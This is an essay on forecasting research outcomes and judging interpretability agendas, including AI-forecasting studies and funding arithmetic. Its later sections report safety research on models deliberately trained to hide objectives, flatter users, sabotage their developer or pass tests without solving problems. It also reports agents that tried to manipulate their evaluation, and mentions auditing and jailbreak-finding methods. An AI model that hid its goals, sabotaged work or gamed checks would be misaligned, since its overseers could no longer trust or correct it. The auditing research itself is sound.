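The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope paid online volunteers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, and varied their incentives. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), they compared the results of 15 such treatments with forecasts from 208 academic experts. The average forecast was close to the real results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts.

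Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the right answer is 2,000 key presses and two experts say 1,800 and 2,300, their average is off by 50. Averaging doesn't help when everyone errs in the same direction.

An expert's citations, academic rank and experience with similar experiments were unrelated to the accuracy of their predictions. Experts as a group predicted the size of the effects better than students and online volunteers did, but they were no better at ranking the treatments. DellaVigna and Pope could also use signs such as effort and accuracy on other questions to identify non-experts who outperformed the experts. In a follow-up that Chicago Booth describes, they changed the volunteers and the task. The results were similar, and changing the volunteers mattered less than experts had expected.

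Researchers have used prediction markets to forecast whether a published finding will replicate, meaning that another team will get the same result when it repeats the experiment. Traders buy a contract that pays $1 if the finding replicates, so a price of $0.70 implies a 70% chance. In 2021 Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four such projects, covering 103 findings from the social and behavioural sciences, of which roughly half replicated. If a price above $0.50 counts as a prediction that the finding will replicate, the markets were right 73% of the time. A survey of the participants was right 71% of the time, so trading added little to the accuracy gained by asking many informed people.

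### Language models as forecasters

A neuroscience test called BrainBench shows a reader two versions of a recent paper's abstract, one with the real results and one altered to report a different outcome. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, the 2024 paper that introduced the test, found that models picked the real version about 81% of the time and human experts about 63%. It also found that the models were right more often when they were confident. But the reader sees the method and the supposed results together, so some of the skill may be in noticing which abstract is more consistent, and someone deciding whether to run an experiment has no results to compare in this way.

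In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested a task closer to a research manager's. Forecasters had to predict which of two ideas, such as two ways to jailbreak a model, would score better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, a fine-tuned model that could look up papers was right 64.4% of the time, while the 25 human experts were right about 49% of the time, no better than chance. The model did almost as well on unpublished ideas, which it can't have read about.

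A later project, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), trained small models that matched or beat leading models at such comparisons, but it hasn't yet measured how much they help people choose what to work on. Both projects also define success as a higher benchmark score. A forecaster could have correctly predicted which SAE would have the lowest reconstruction error in 2024 and still learned very little about whether SAEs would make models understandable.

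### How long do open problems stay open?

Mathematics has the longest record of whole problems with clear endings. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, took 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 of them settled and 84 open. The waiting times roughly fitted a constant chance of about 1% a year, which means an average wait of 100 years. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, fitted a slower rate to a similar list, at which half the conjectures are still open after 117 years. If λ is the yearly rate,

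P(solved within *t* years) = 1 − e^(−λ*t*)

For a funder with a ten-year deadline, Hisano and Sornette's rate gives a 9.5% chance that a conjecture will be solved in time, and Bergal's gives about 6%. This formula gives a conjecture the same chance of being solved next year whether it was posed yesterday or a century ago.

Hisano and Sornette used their rate to estimate a 41% chance that by 2024 somebody would settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Nobody did, which is only weak evidence against a 41% forecast. But the figure itself looks wrong, because it is what the formula gives for the whole 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. By 2012 the problem had already been open for 41 of those years, and the same rate gives only 11% for the remaining 12. They say they also took into account growth in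 the number of mathematicians, which would raise the 11% somewhat.

Hisano and Sornette themselves thought the data were too sparse and unstable to support a firm conclusion. Lists of famous conjectures leave out many that mathematicians settled within a few years, and over-represent problems that became famous because they were hard.

In 2026 AI models made these base rates much less useful. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that a dinner guest asked him on 19 November whether an AI proof of the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was still several years away. Aaronson answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more. The proof was out by the next morning. Based on the historical rate, the chance of a proof over the following year would have been about 1%.

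Choosing a rate to replace the old one is harder. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collected 717 records of open problems from papers that used AI and labelled 510 of them fully resolved, but people mostly write papers about problems they made progress on. OpenAI's October attempt at about 4,000 problems is a better guide. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of its 372 results, or about 234, were full solutions and that most of the others covered special cases.

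*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is stricter. It fixed its list of 68 problems, all posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, before any model tried them, and allowed $300 per problem. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. After further attempts, some of which cost more, 63 problems were still open.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and to estimate its chance for each. After they removed unclear and already settled cases, 87 remained. The model's estimates implied that it would solve about 54 of these, but it solved nine.

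| Set of problems | Problems | Fully solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that used AI (*The Gold Rush in AI4Math*) | 717 | 510 | 71% |
| Conjectures the model chose (Khaitan and colleagues) | 87 | 9 | 10% |
| OpenAI's October release (Leech and colleagues) | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |
| Erdős problems, first $300 attempt (*FrontierMath Erdős*) | 68 | 2 | 3% |

The geometry experiment also shows that a forecaster can be badly wrong about the odds and still be worth consulting. The model's estimates were so inflated that answering "50%" every time would have scored better. But Khaitan and colleagues found that the model gave a random success a higher estimate than a random failure about 71% of the time. It solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, and only five of the other 70. These estimates would have helped someone decide which conjecture to try first, but a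 budget based on 54 solutions would have been far off, because the model solved only nine.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reviewed what several groups had expected of AI since early 2025. He found that superforecasters (people with unusually good records on geopolitical questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little. The leaders of AI companies were the main group that expected too much, and only slightly.

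| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths questions (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
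| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open maths problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts were mostly bolder than average but still too low. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a maths problem by the end of 2027. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Forecasters got some things right, including that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

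Nearly all of these misses come from underestimating how fast AI models would improve, so they are closer to one large error than to five separate ones, and averaging the forecasts couldn't have removed it. They also don't show that pessimists about interpretability are wrong. Better models may do more interpretability research, but they also leave less time for it and may be harder to understand.

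### Is a proof that P ≠ NP near?

Scott Aaronson and Lance Fortnow have both studied computational complexity for decades, and both believe that P ≠ NP. In late November 2026 they read the same new results and disagreed about how close a proof is.

The most relevant result was an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, which Anthropic's models proved first and OpenAI's models proved later the same day. It concerns the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers. The permanent has the same formula as the determinant, except that every term is added and none subtracted. A computer can find the determinant quickly, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on a blog that Fortnow shares with Bill Gasarch, called it the year's most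 important result in the field. Researchers had regarded the problem as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

A day later OpenAI released its proof that matrix multiplication can't be done in close to *n*² steps. Aaronson had never expected this to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

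Eight days after that, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow predicted that he won't see a P versus NP proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof has to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and he thinks nobody has a good approach. A month earlier, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admitted that he had failed to foresee AI finding proofs by itself. He said he had given up predicting what it would prove next, except that he thinks P versus NP needs techniques AI won't come up with.

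They disagree because Aaronson counts P ≠ NP among the impossibility results that have started to fall, while Fortnow thinks it differs from them in kind. A commenter on Fortnow's post objected that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months, so being sure it will fail is like being sure that people would have failed for centuries. That seems a strong reply to Fortnow's certainty, though it doesn't show that a proof is near. Neither man gave a probability, and "not far" has no date, so it will be hard to judge later how wrong either of them was.

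Gasarch's record on the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved in October, has a similar problem. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, in 2016 he expected one by 2026, and in January 2026 he expected one by 2046. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), he says the last forecast was technically right but wrong in substance, because he had expected to wait ten to twenty years, not a few months.

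### From experiments to agendas

An expert who predicts single experiments well may still misjudge a whole research agenda, because small errors multiply across its steps. Suppose an agenda needs ten steps to succeed, and an expert gives each a 90% chance when the true figure is 80%. The expert would then give the whole agenda a 35% chance instead of 11%. In practice, a team can replace a step that fails. This raises the agenda's chance of success, but predicting that chance then requires judging methods that nobody has invented yet.

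There are also too few research agendas to show who is good at judging them. Someone guessing at random would have less than one chance in 100,000 of matching the markets' accuracy on the 103 replications, but nearly one chance in five of being right about at least four of five agendas. The five agendas would also have to be comparable. Protein structure prediction, neural networks and machine translation all eventually succeeded, but they had little else in common with one another or with interpretability.

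Predictions about a research agenda are harder to check than predictions about whether a single study will replicate. A trader in a replication market learns within a year or two whether the study held up, and usually can't affect the result. A well-known researcher who calls an agenda hopeless may drive away the people who would have made it work, and then appear to have been right. Even a forecaster with no influence may wait ten years for a result, and the agenda's goal may have changed by then.

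Tractability is a further difficulty because it is a conditional question about how much more a field would achieve if it had more people. The field either gets those people or it doesn't, so nobody can directly check the difference between the two outcomes. AI forecasters haven't solved this problem yet, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the types on which they are still unproven. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which a team of the ten best AI systems was statistically level with ten professional forecasters, but the contest used ordinary questions about events.

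The interpretability forecasts that can already be checked mostly concern single papers or experiments. Shortly before *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared in May 2024, Stephen Casper published probabilities for ten things that Anthropic's next big SAE paper might do. He gave at least 80% to three kinds of demonstration, such as showing features that look meaningful, and at most 25% to each of seven more practical achievements, such as fixing a harmful behaviour as well as existing techniques can. By his own scoring, only the three demonstrations happened. His probabilities implied between three and four successes, so he was well calibrated, though slightly too hopeful. Google DeepMind's team did worse when it expected SAE features to beat a linear probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks, which they didn't.

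It is too early to judge Dario Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, or his longer-term bet on an "MRI for AI". Neither has an agreed test. Without a list of the problems a model actually has, people could look at the same tools in 2027 and disagree about whether the tools detect most of those problems.

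## How could interpretability's prospects be judged better?

A goal with a date but no agreed test, like Dario Amodei's for 2027, invites an argument about whether anyone has met it. A funder, or a team choosing what to work on, can avoid that by writing down five things before the work starts:

1. the goal, and the date for reaching it
2. the strongest simple alternative, which the work has to beat
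3. the test, and the score that counts as success
4. the probability of reaching that score
5. the result that would change the decision, and what the new decision would be

A hypothetical entry might read: "By the end of 2027, AI investigators with a tool that reads activations will find a model's hidden behaviour at least ten percentage points more often than investigators with the best tool that reads only its answers." Both groups will work on models they haven't seen before. The funder gives this a 25% chance and will move half the money elsewhere if the gap is under three points.

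Google DeepMind's test of SAEs on harmful requests came fairly close to this. But after the SAEs lost, the team still had to decide how much one loss should count, which is easier to do before a disappointing result.

### Public goals with dates

Anthropic (2026) publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. The company hopes that public goals will push its departments to coordinate and that other developers will publish their own. It also archives old goals, with its reasons for changing them, so outsiders can check what it said it would do.

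One goal Anthropic set in February 2026 was to build an internal system for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would do this by January 2027. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), it met the goal in October. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of safety classifier. Anthropic judged the result itself, and the comparison covered only biological weapons, although the goal also mentioned chemical ones. Still, Anthropic had chosen in advance what to compare the system with and how, so readers would have recognised a failure.

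The roadmap also included a goal for interpretability, as part of a larger goal of checking that Claude behaves as Anthropic intends. Anthropic aimed to use interpretability by 1 October 2026 in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It had only moderate confidence in the interpretability part of the assessment, compared with high confidence in the rest, and warned that applying these techniques to a new model might take longer than releasing the model.

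On 19 October Anthropic retired the larger goal while it reconsiders which alignment goals are most effective. It wrote that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, include interpretability evidence. Anthropic didn't say whether this evidence went beyond what behavioural tests had found. None of the dated goals left on the roadmap is about interpretability.

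This doesn't show that the work failed. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers exposed hidden misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by steering it, so on a generous reading the company had met the goal before setting it. On a stricter reading, interpretability would have to reveal something important about every new model. "Meaningful signal" fits both readings, and "moderate confidence" could mean 50% or 80%. A clearer goal would have been for a team with interpretability tools to find, in three of the next five audits, a serious problem that a separate team without them had missed. Anthropic does well on the first part of the three-question test for changed standards because it announced the change, but it hasn't yet published a new standard.

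### Games with a known answer

People who audit a real model can't tell what they have missed. In an auditing game, one group trains a problem into a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game, which Amodei cited as evidence of progress. They trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, even when those scores conflicted with what people wanted. The model learned of 52 fictional biases in these graders, such as scoring recipes higher for including chocolate where it doesn't belong. It then learned to hide its objective when questioned.

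VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes four teams that tried to find a model's objective. Three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only use the model through its ordinary interface and failed despite extensive efforts.

The result shows that access matters, but not which kind. The successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so they might have succeeded without studying activations. Some did use SAEs, and found features that were active when the model was reasoning about its objective. Making the model write the user's next message instead of its own also worked. The model had learned to hide its objective only when writing as the assistant, so it sometimes revealed the objective when writing as the user.

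People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved the same game in 13% of attempts, and a system that combined the findings of many agents solved it in 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on a new one.

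The SAEs in the original game also had an unusual advantage, because their training data included the documents that taught the model about the biases. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Meta's Llama 3.3 and examined it with an ordinary SAE. One feature was active where the model exploited a bias, but in Llama 3.3 itself the same feature mostly responded to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers didn't know whether it would have led an auditor to the objective. In the original game, making the model write the user's message had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and a related trick had done so in 11.4%. Both almost always failed on the new model.

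### Fifty-six models instead of one

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models that had 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An AI investigator questioned each model with the help of one extra tool, then made ten guesses at what it was hiding. The investigator succeeded if any guess was right.

With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target model's internals. It used another AI model to write many different texts for the target to continue, outside the usual chat format. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

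How much a tool helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target. Tools that use activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on targets that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On targets with the stronger training, the same tools lowered the rate by three to four points. On the hardest targets, which had also learned the behaviour from example conversations, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 points.

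An investigator can also fail to use good evidence that a tool finds. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The SAE picked out features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general coding questions. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable one might have followed up on those features.

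A tool that succeeds in one auditing game may well fail in the next, and it could perform differently again on real models. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model narrowly on one behaviour may leave traces that are easier to find than those of a problem that develops gradually.

These games can also show how well a simpler alternative, behavioural auditing, works. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the behavioural audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They gave an auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. Working with an automated agent, the auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent alone flagged only one saboteur, because it lost the evidence against the other two when summarising thousands of transcripts. The saboteurs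 hadn't learned to conceal anything. An interpretability tool has little room to improve on this audit for such open sabotage, but much more when a model hides what it is doing.

Marks told VentureBeat that developers might one day give a model to expert auditors and take some assurance if they found nothing. Developers can't judge how much assurance to take without knowing how often those auditors would find a real problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that auditors never raise a false alarm. If they would catch a hidden goal 58% of the time, an audit that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If they would catch it only 22% of the time, which is the average across tools on AuditBench's hardest targets, the chance falls only to 8%.

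### A model with 432 parameters

A game for complete understanding is harder to design, because researchers don't agree on what a complete explanation contains. The Alignment Research Center (ARC, which is unrelated to ARC Prize) has proposed one answer and, in January 2026, released *AlgZoo*, a set of models to test it on. The models have 8 to 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. At that time, the largest model ARC's researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. The next largest they had put substantial effort into had 432, and they had failed to understand it fully.

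ARC's idea is that someone who understands why a model performs well should be able to work out its accuracy from its weights, without trying it on examples. The obvious alternative is to run the model on random inputs and count the correct answers. With *n* inputs and a true accuracy of *p*, the typical error of that count is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The 432-parameter model is right 95.3% of the time, so running it on 10,000 inputs is enough to estimate its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC's challenge is to estimate the accuracy at least as well from the model's structure, using no more computation than those runs.

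A stricter standard, which ARC calls surprise accounting, measures in bits how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. A check that had an even chance of coming out either way adds one bit. ARC considers a model fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it during training.

ARC worked through this for a model with ten parameters, which picks the smaller of two numbers and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. Checking the signs and rough sizes of the parameters took 14 bits, and comparing some coefficients took 4. Requiring two pairs of coefficients to agree to about one part in 2¹¹ used another 22 bits. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about as much selection as training had done, so ARC is fairly comfortable calling this full understanding.

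The same approach would take far too many checks on the 432-parameter model, which handles lists of ten numbers with 16 hidden neurons. ARC's researchers worked out what five of the neurons do. One roughly tracks the largest number up to a certain point, for example, and others relate to the largest number when one item is left out. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons, that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained model have denser connections, and small errors in the approximate descriptions add up. The researchers hadn't shown that the trained model does the task the same way as the network they built.

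ARC calls understanding these models practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, which can easily do the same tasks. That may be slightly too strong, because a large model has room for a simpler method, like the one in the handmade network, while fitting the task into 16 neurons may produce an unusually tangled one. Some people would also reject ARC's definition, because an algorithm could estimate the accuracy without any person understanding the model. ARC itself doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for its approach. Still, the test takes few resources to run and has an objective score. Anyone who thinks full understanding is within reach should be willing to predict when somebody will pass it.

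Researchers who aim for complete understanding could also set intermediate deadlines. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* proposed a laboratory that would fully understand one-layer language models before moving to two layers and then four. If the second stage took ten times as long as the first, funders would learn that the approach might scale poorly long before anyone tried it on a commercial model.

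### Scoring the same finding in five ways

For findings about a single circuit or feature, Barez and colleagues propose a common set of five scores:

- Attribution faithfulness: do the scores that a method gives to parts of a model match what happens when researchers change those parts?
- Completeness: how much of the behaviour does the explanation cover?
- Stability: does the finding survive a new random seed, different settings or a reworded prompt?
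- Causal validity: are these parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour?
- Human interpretability: can people predict or repair the model better with the explanation than without it?

An invented example shows why one score isn't enough. A model solves 80% of some problems. Disabling a proposed circuit lowers this to 20%, and disabling everything else lowers it to 60%. Then

necessity = 1 − 20/80 = 75%

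sufficiency = 60/80 = 75%

These scores are respectable. But suppose that disabling the circuit also lowers performance on two unrelated tasks by 30 points each. Specificity is the effect on the target task divided by the total effect on all three tasks, so it is 60/(60 + 30 + 30), or 50%. The circuit probably does something more general than its discoverers thought, like the Donkey Kong transistors.

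The recommended procedure is to first define the model, the behaviour and the criteria for success, then choose baselines, which for Barez and colleagues include random directions and single neurons. Researchers then apply the method with several seeds and settings, measure all five things, and report them along with the failures.

The framework would make it much harder to publish only a flattering number, but it wouldn't prevent bad measurements. One suggested measure of completeness, loss recovered, can make SAEs look better than they are. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics aren't the only reasonable ones, that thresholds may be arbitrary, and that studies with people are slow and expensive. The framework is also meant for judging existing findings. To learn about an agenda's prospects, someone would have to apply the same measurements every year and see whether the scores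 rise on larger models.

### When the proxy becomes the goal

Auditing games are proxy tasks, since the people who design them mostly care about future models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* offers a useful check for choosing a proxy: if you succeeded at it, would you believe you were closer to the goal? DeepMind's team judged that the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders failed this check.

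A proxy that passes can still go wrong once people work hard to improve the score, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an example from outside interpretability. Anthropic gave AI agents an alignment problem with one objective score, and the agents did better than human researchers. On new tasks, their best method scored 0.94 in mathematics but only 0.47 in code, and the gains disappeared when Anthropic tried the approach in production. Anthropic used only one simple evaluation there, so another might have shown some benefit. But the company acknowledged that the agents tended to exploit quirks of particular models and datasets, and they also repeatedly tried to manipulate the evaluation.

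If fifty interpretability teams try to improve their scores on AuditBench, some will find methods that suit Llama models with planted behaviours, even if nobody cheats. To guard against this, someone outside those teams could keep a set of models hidden until the teams have finished, including some trained in ways that nobody has used before.

Another objection to proxy tasks is that the use of an important discovery is rarely clear in advance. Potts gives the example of Zeiler and Fergus, who in 2013 developed a way of seeing what an image classifier responds to and used it to find a better classifier. This supports the objection only weakly, because they quickly found the use themselves. Induction heads are a better example, because others later found a use for them that their discoverers weren't looking for.

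The objection is strong against asking for an application but weaker against asking for a prediction. DeepMind's team accepts predictions as proxy tasks. For example, researchers who claim that a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations can predict that removing the direction will make the model comply with harmful requests. Darwin, the critics' favourite example, also made predictions. In 1862 he inferred from an orchid's shape that a moth with an extraordinarily long tongue must pollinate it. Biologists didn't describe the moth until 1903, though, so an assessor with a ten-year limit would have recorded no success. Funders who want discoveries of this kind should probably set aside some money for curiosity-driven research and review every few years what that money has produced as a whole, instead of asking researchers to justify each project.

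### A worked assessment

Wiblin describes Neel Nanda's change of mind as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Under the funders' formula, those can be equally good bets. Choosing between them requires estimates, which are easy to get wrong for multi-step projects.

Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. A funder can spend €30 million over five years on a tool that finds hidden objectives by reading activations. Success would be worth €100 million. The tool has to clear four steps:

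- beat the best behavioural audit on models with planted objectives
- do it again on models trained in other ways
- work on a leading commercial model
- keep working on that model's successor

Suppose the funder thinks that each step, considered alone, has a 60% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all four succeed is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. The expected benefit is then €13 million, so the funder should refuse.

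The steps are probably not independent, because they all depend on what models are like inside. Perhaps there is an even chance that models store their objectives in an orderly way. If they do, each step has a 90% chance, and if they don't, each has a 30% chance. Any one step still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance of clearing all four is now

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 33%

The funder can get the same answer by multiplying the chances of each step succeeding given that the earlier ones did. These conditional probabilities rise from 60% to 75%, 84% and then 88%, because each success makes it more likely that models are orderly. Using 60% for all four steps would ignore that evidence.

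Success at one step can also reduce the chance of success at a later one. For example, if developers responded to a working tool by training models in ways that defeated it, success at the third step would make the fourth harder.

Now suppose the first step is an auditing game that costs €3 million of the €30 million. The funder can commit to the whole programme at the start, or fund the game first and continue only if the tool succeeds and the rest of the programme still looks worth its cost.

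| What the funder believes (invented) | Chance of clearing all four steps | Net value of committing at once | Net value of paying for the game first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps are independent | 13% | −€17.0 million | −€3.0 million |
| 50% chance that models are orderly | 33% | +€3.2 million | +€14.0 million |
| 30% chance that models are orderly | 20% | −€9.8 million | +€4.3 million |

In the second row, the game is worth having because it saves €27 million in the 40% of cases where the tool fails early. In the third row, the funder should refuse to commit to the programme but still pay for the game, because a win would raise the chance of overall success from 20% to 42%. So a funder can be right both to think an agenda will probably fail and to fund its next experiment.

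The game has no value in the first row, because even a win would raise the chance of overall success only to 22%, which doesn't justify spending the remaining €27 million. A cheap test is useful only if its result helps predict whether the later steps will succeed. A game played on the easiest models would cost about the same, but a tool might win it whether or not models in general are orderly.

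Testing first also causes a delay. In the second row, it is no longer better than committing at once if the delay reduces the later chance of success by about a third. That could easily happen if the deadline is five years away and the game takes a year to run.

### Keeping a small effort going

On these figures, a funder who thinks there is less than about a 21% chance that models are orderly shouldn't pay even for the game. But that threshold assumes success is worth €100 million. At a 5% chance of orderly models, the programme has about a 4% chance of success, so if success were worth €1 billion, the expected benefit would be about €40 million, more than the programme costs.

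This is essentially the argument for ambitious interpretability, and it is easy to abuse because nobody can reliably tell a 4% chance from a 0.4% chance, and an enthusiast can always imagine a larger benefit. A large potential benefit is therefore a reason to consider a project that will probably fail, but a funder needs something else to decide how much to spend on it.

One consideration is how hard it would be to restart interpretability research after it stopped. If everyone who can trace a circuit moves to other work, rebuilding a team could take years. Paying a few people to maintain the skills and tools would insure against that. This makes most sense when no one else is doing the work, when it might succeed in situations where simple methods fail, and when some foreseeable event could greatly improve the odds. For ambitious interpretability, one such event would be the arrival of AI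 systems that can do research well and cheaply, because much of the work consists of enormous numbers of small checks.

The team should be large enough to run real experiments but small enough that the funder can afford to lose the money. It should also have its own version of the five-part record. For example, a group of ten might aim to meet ARC's challenge on the 432-parameter model within two years, and the funder might agree to expand the group if it succeeds and the method also works on larger models. If it fails, the funder might keep three people on to try again with better AI tools. If another laboratory takes up the same work, the funder can stop funding the team.
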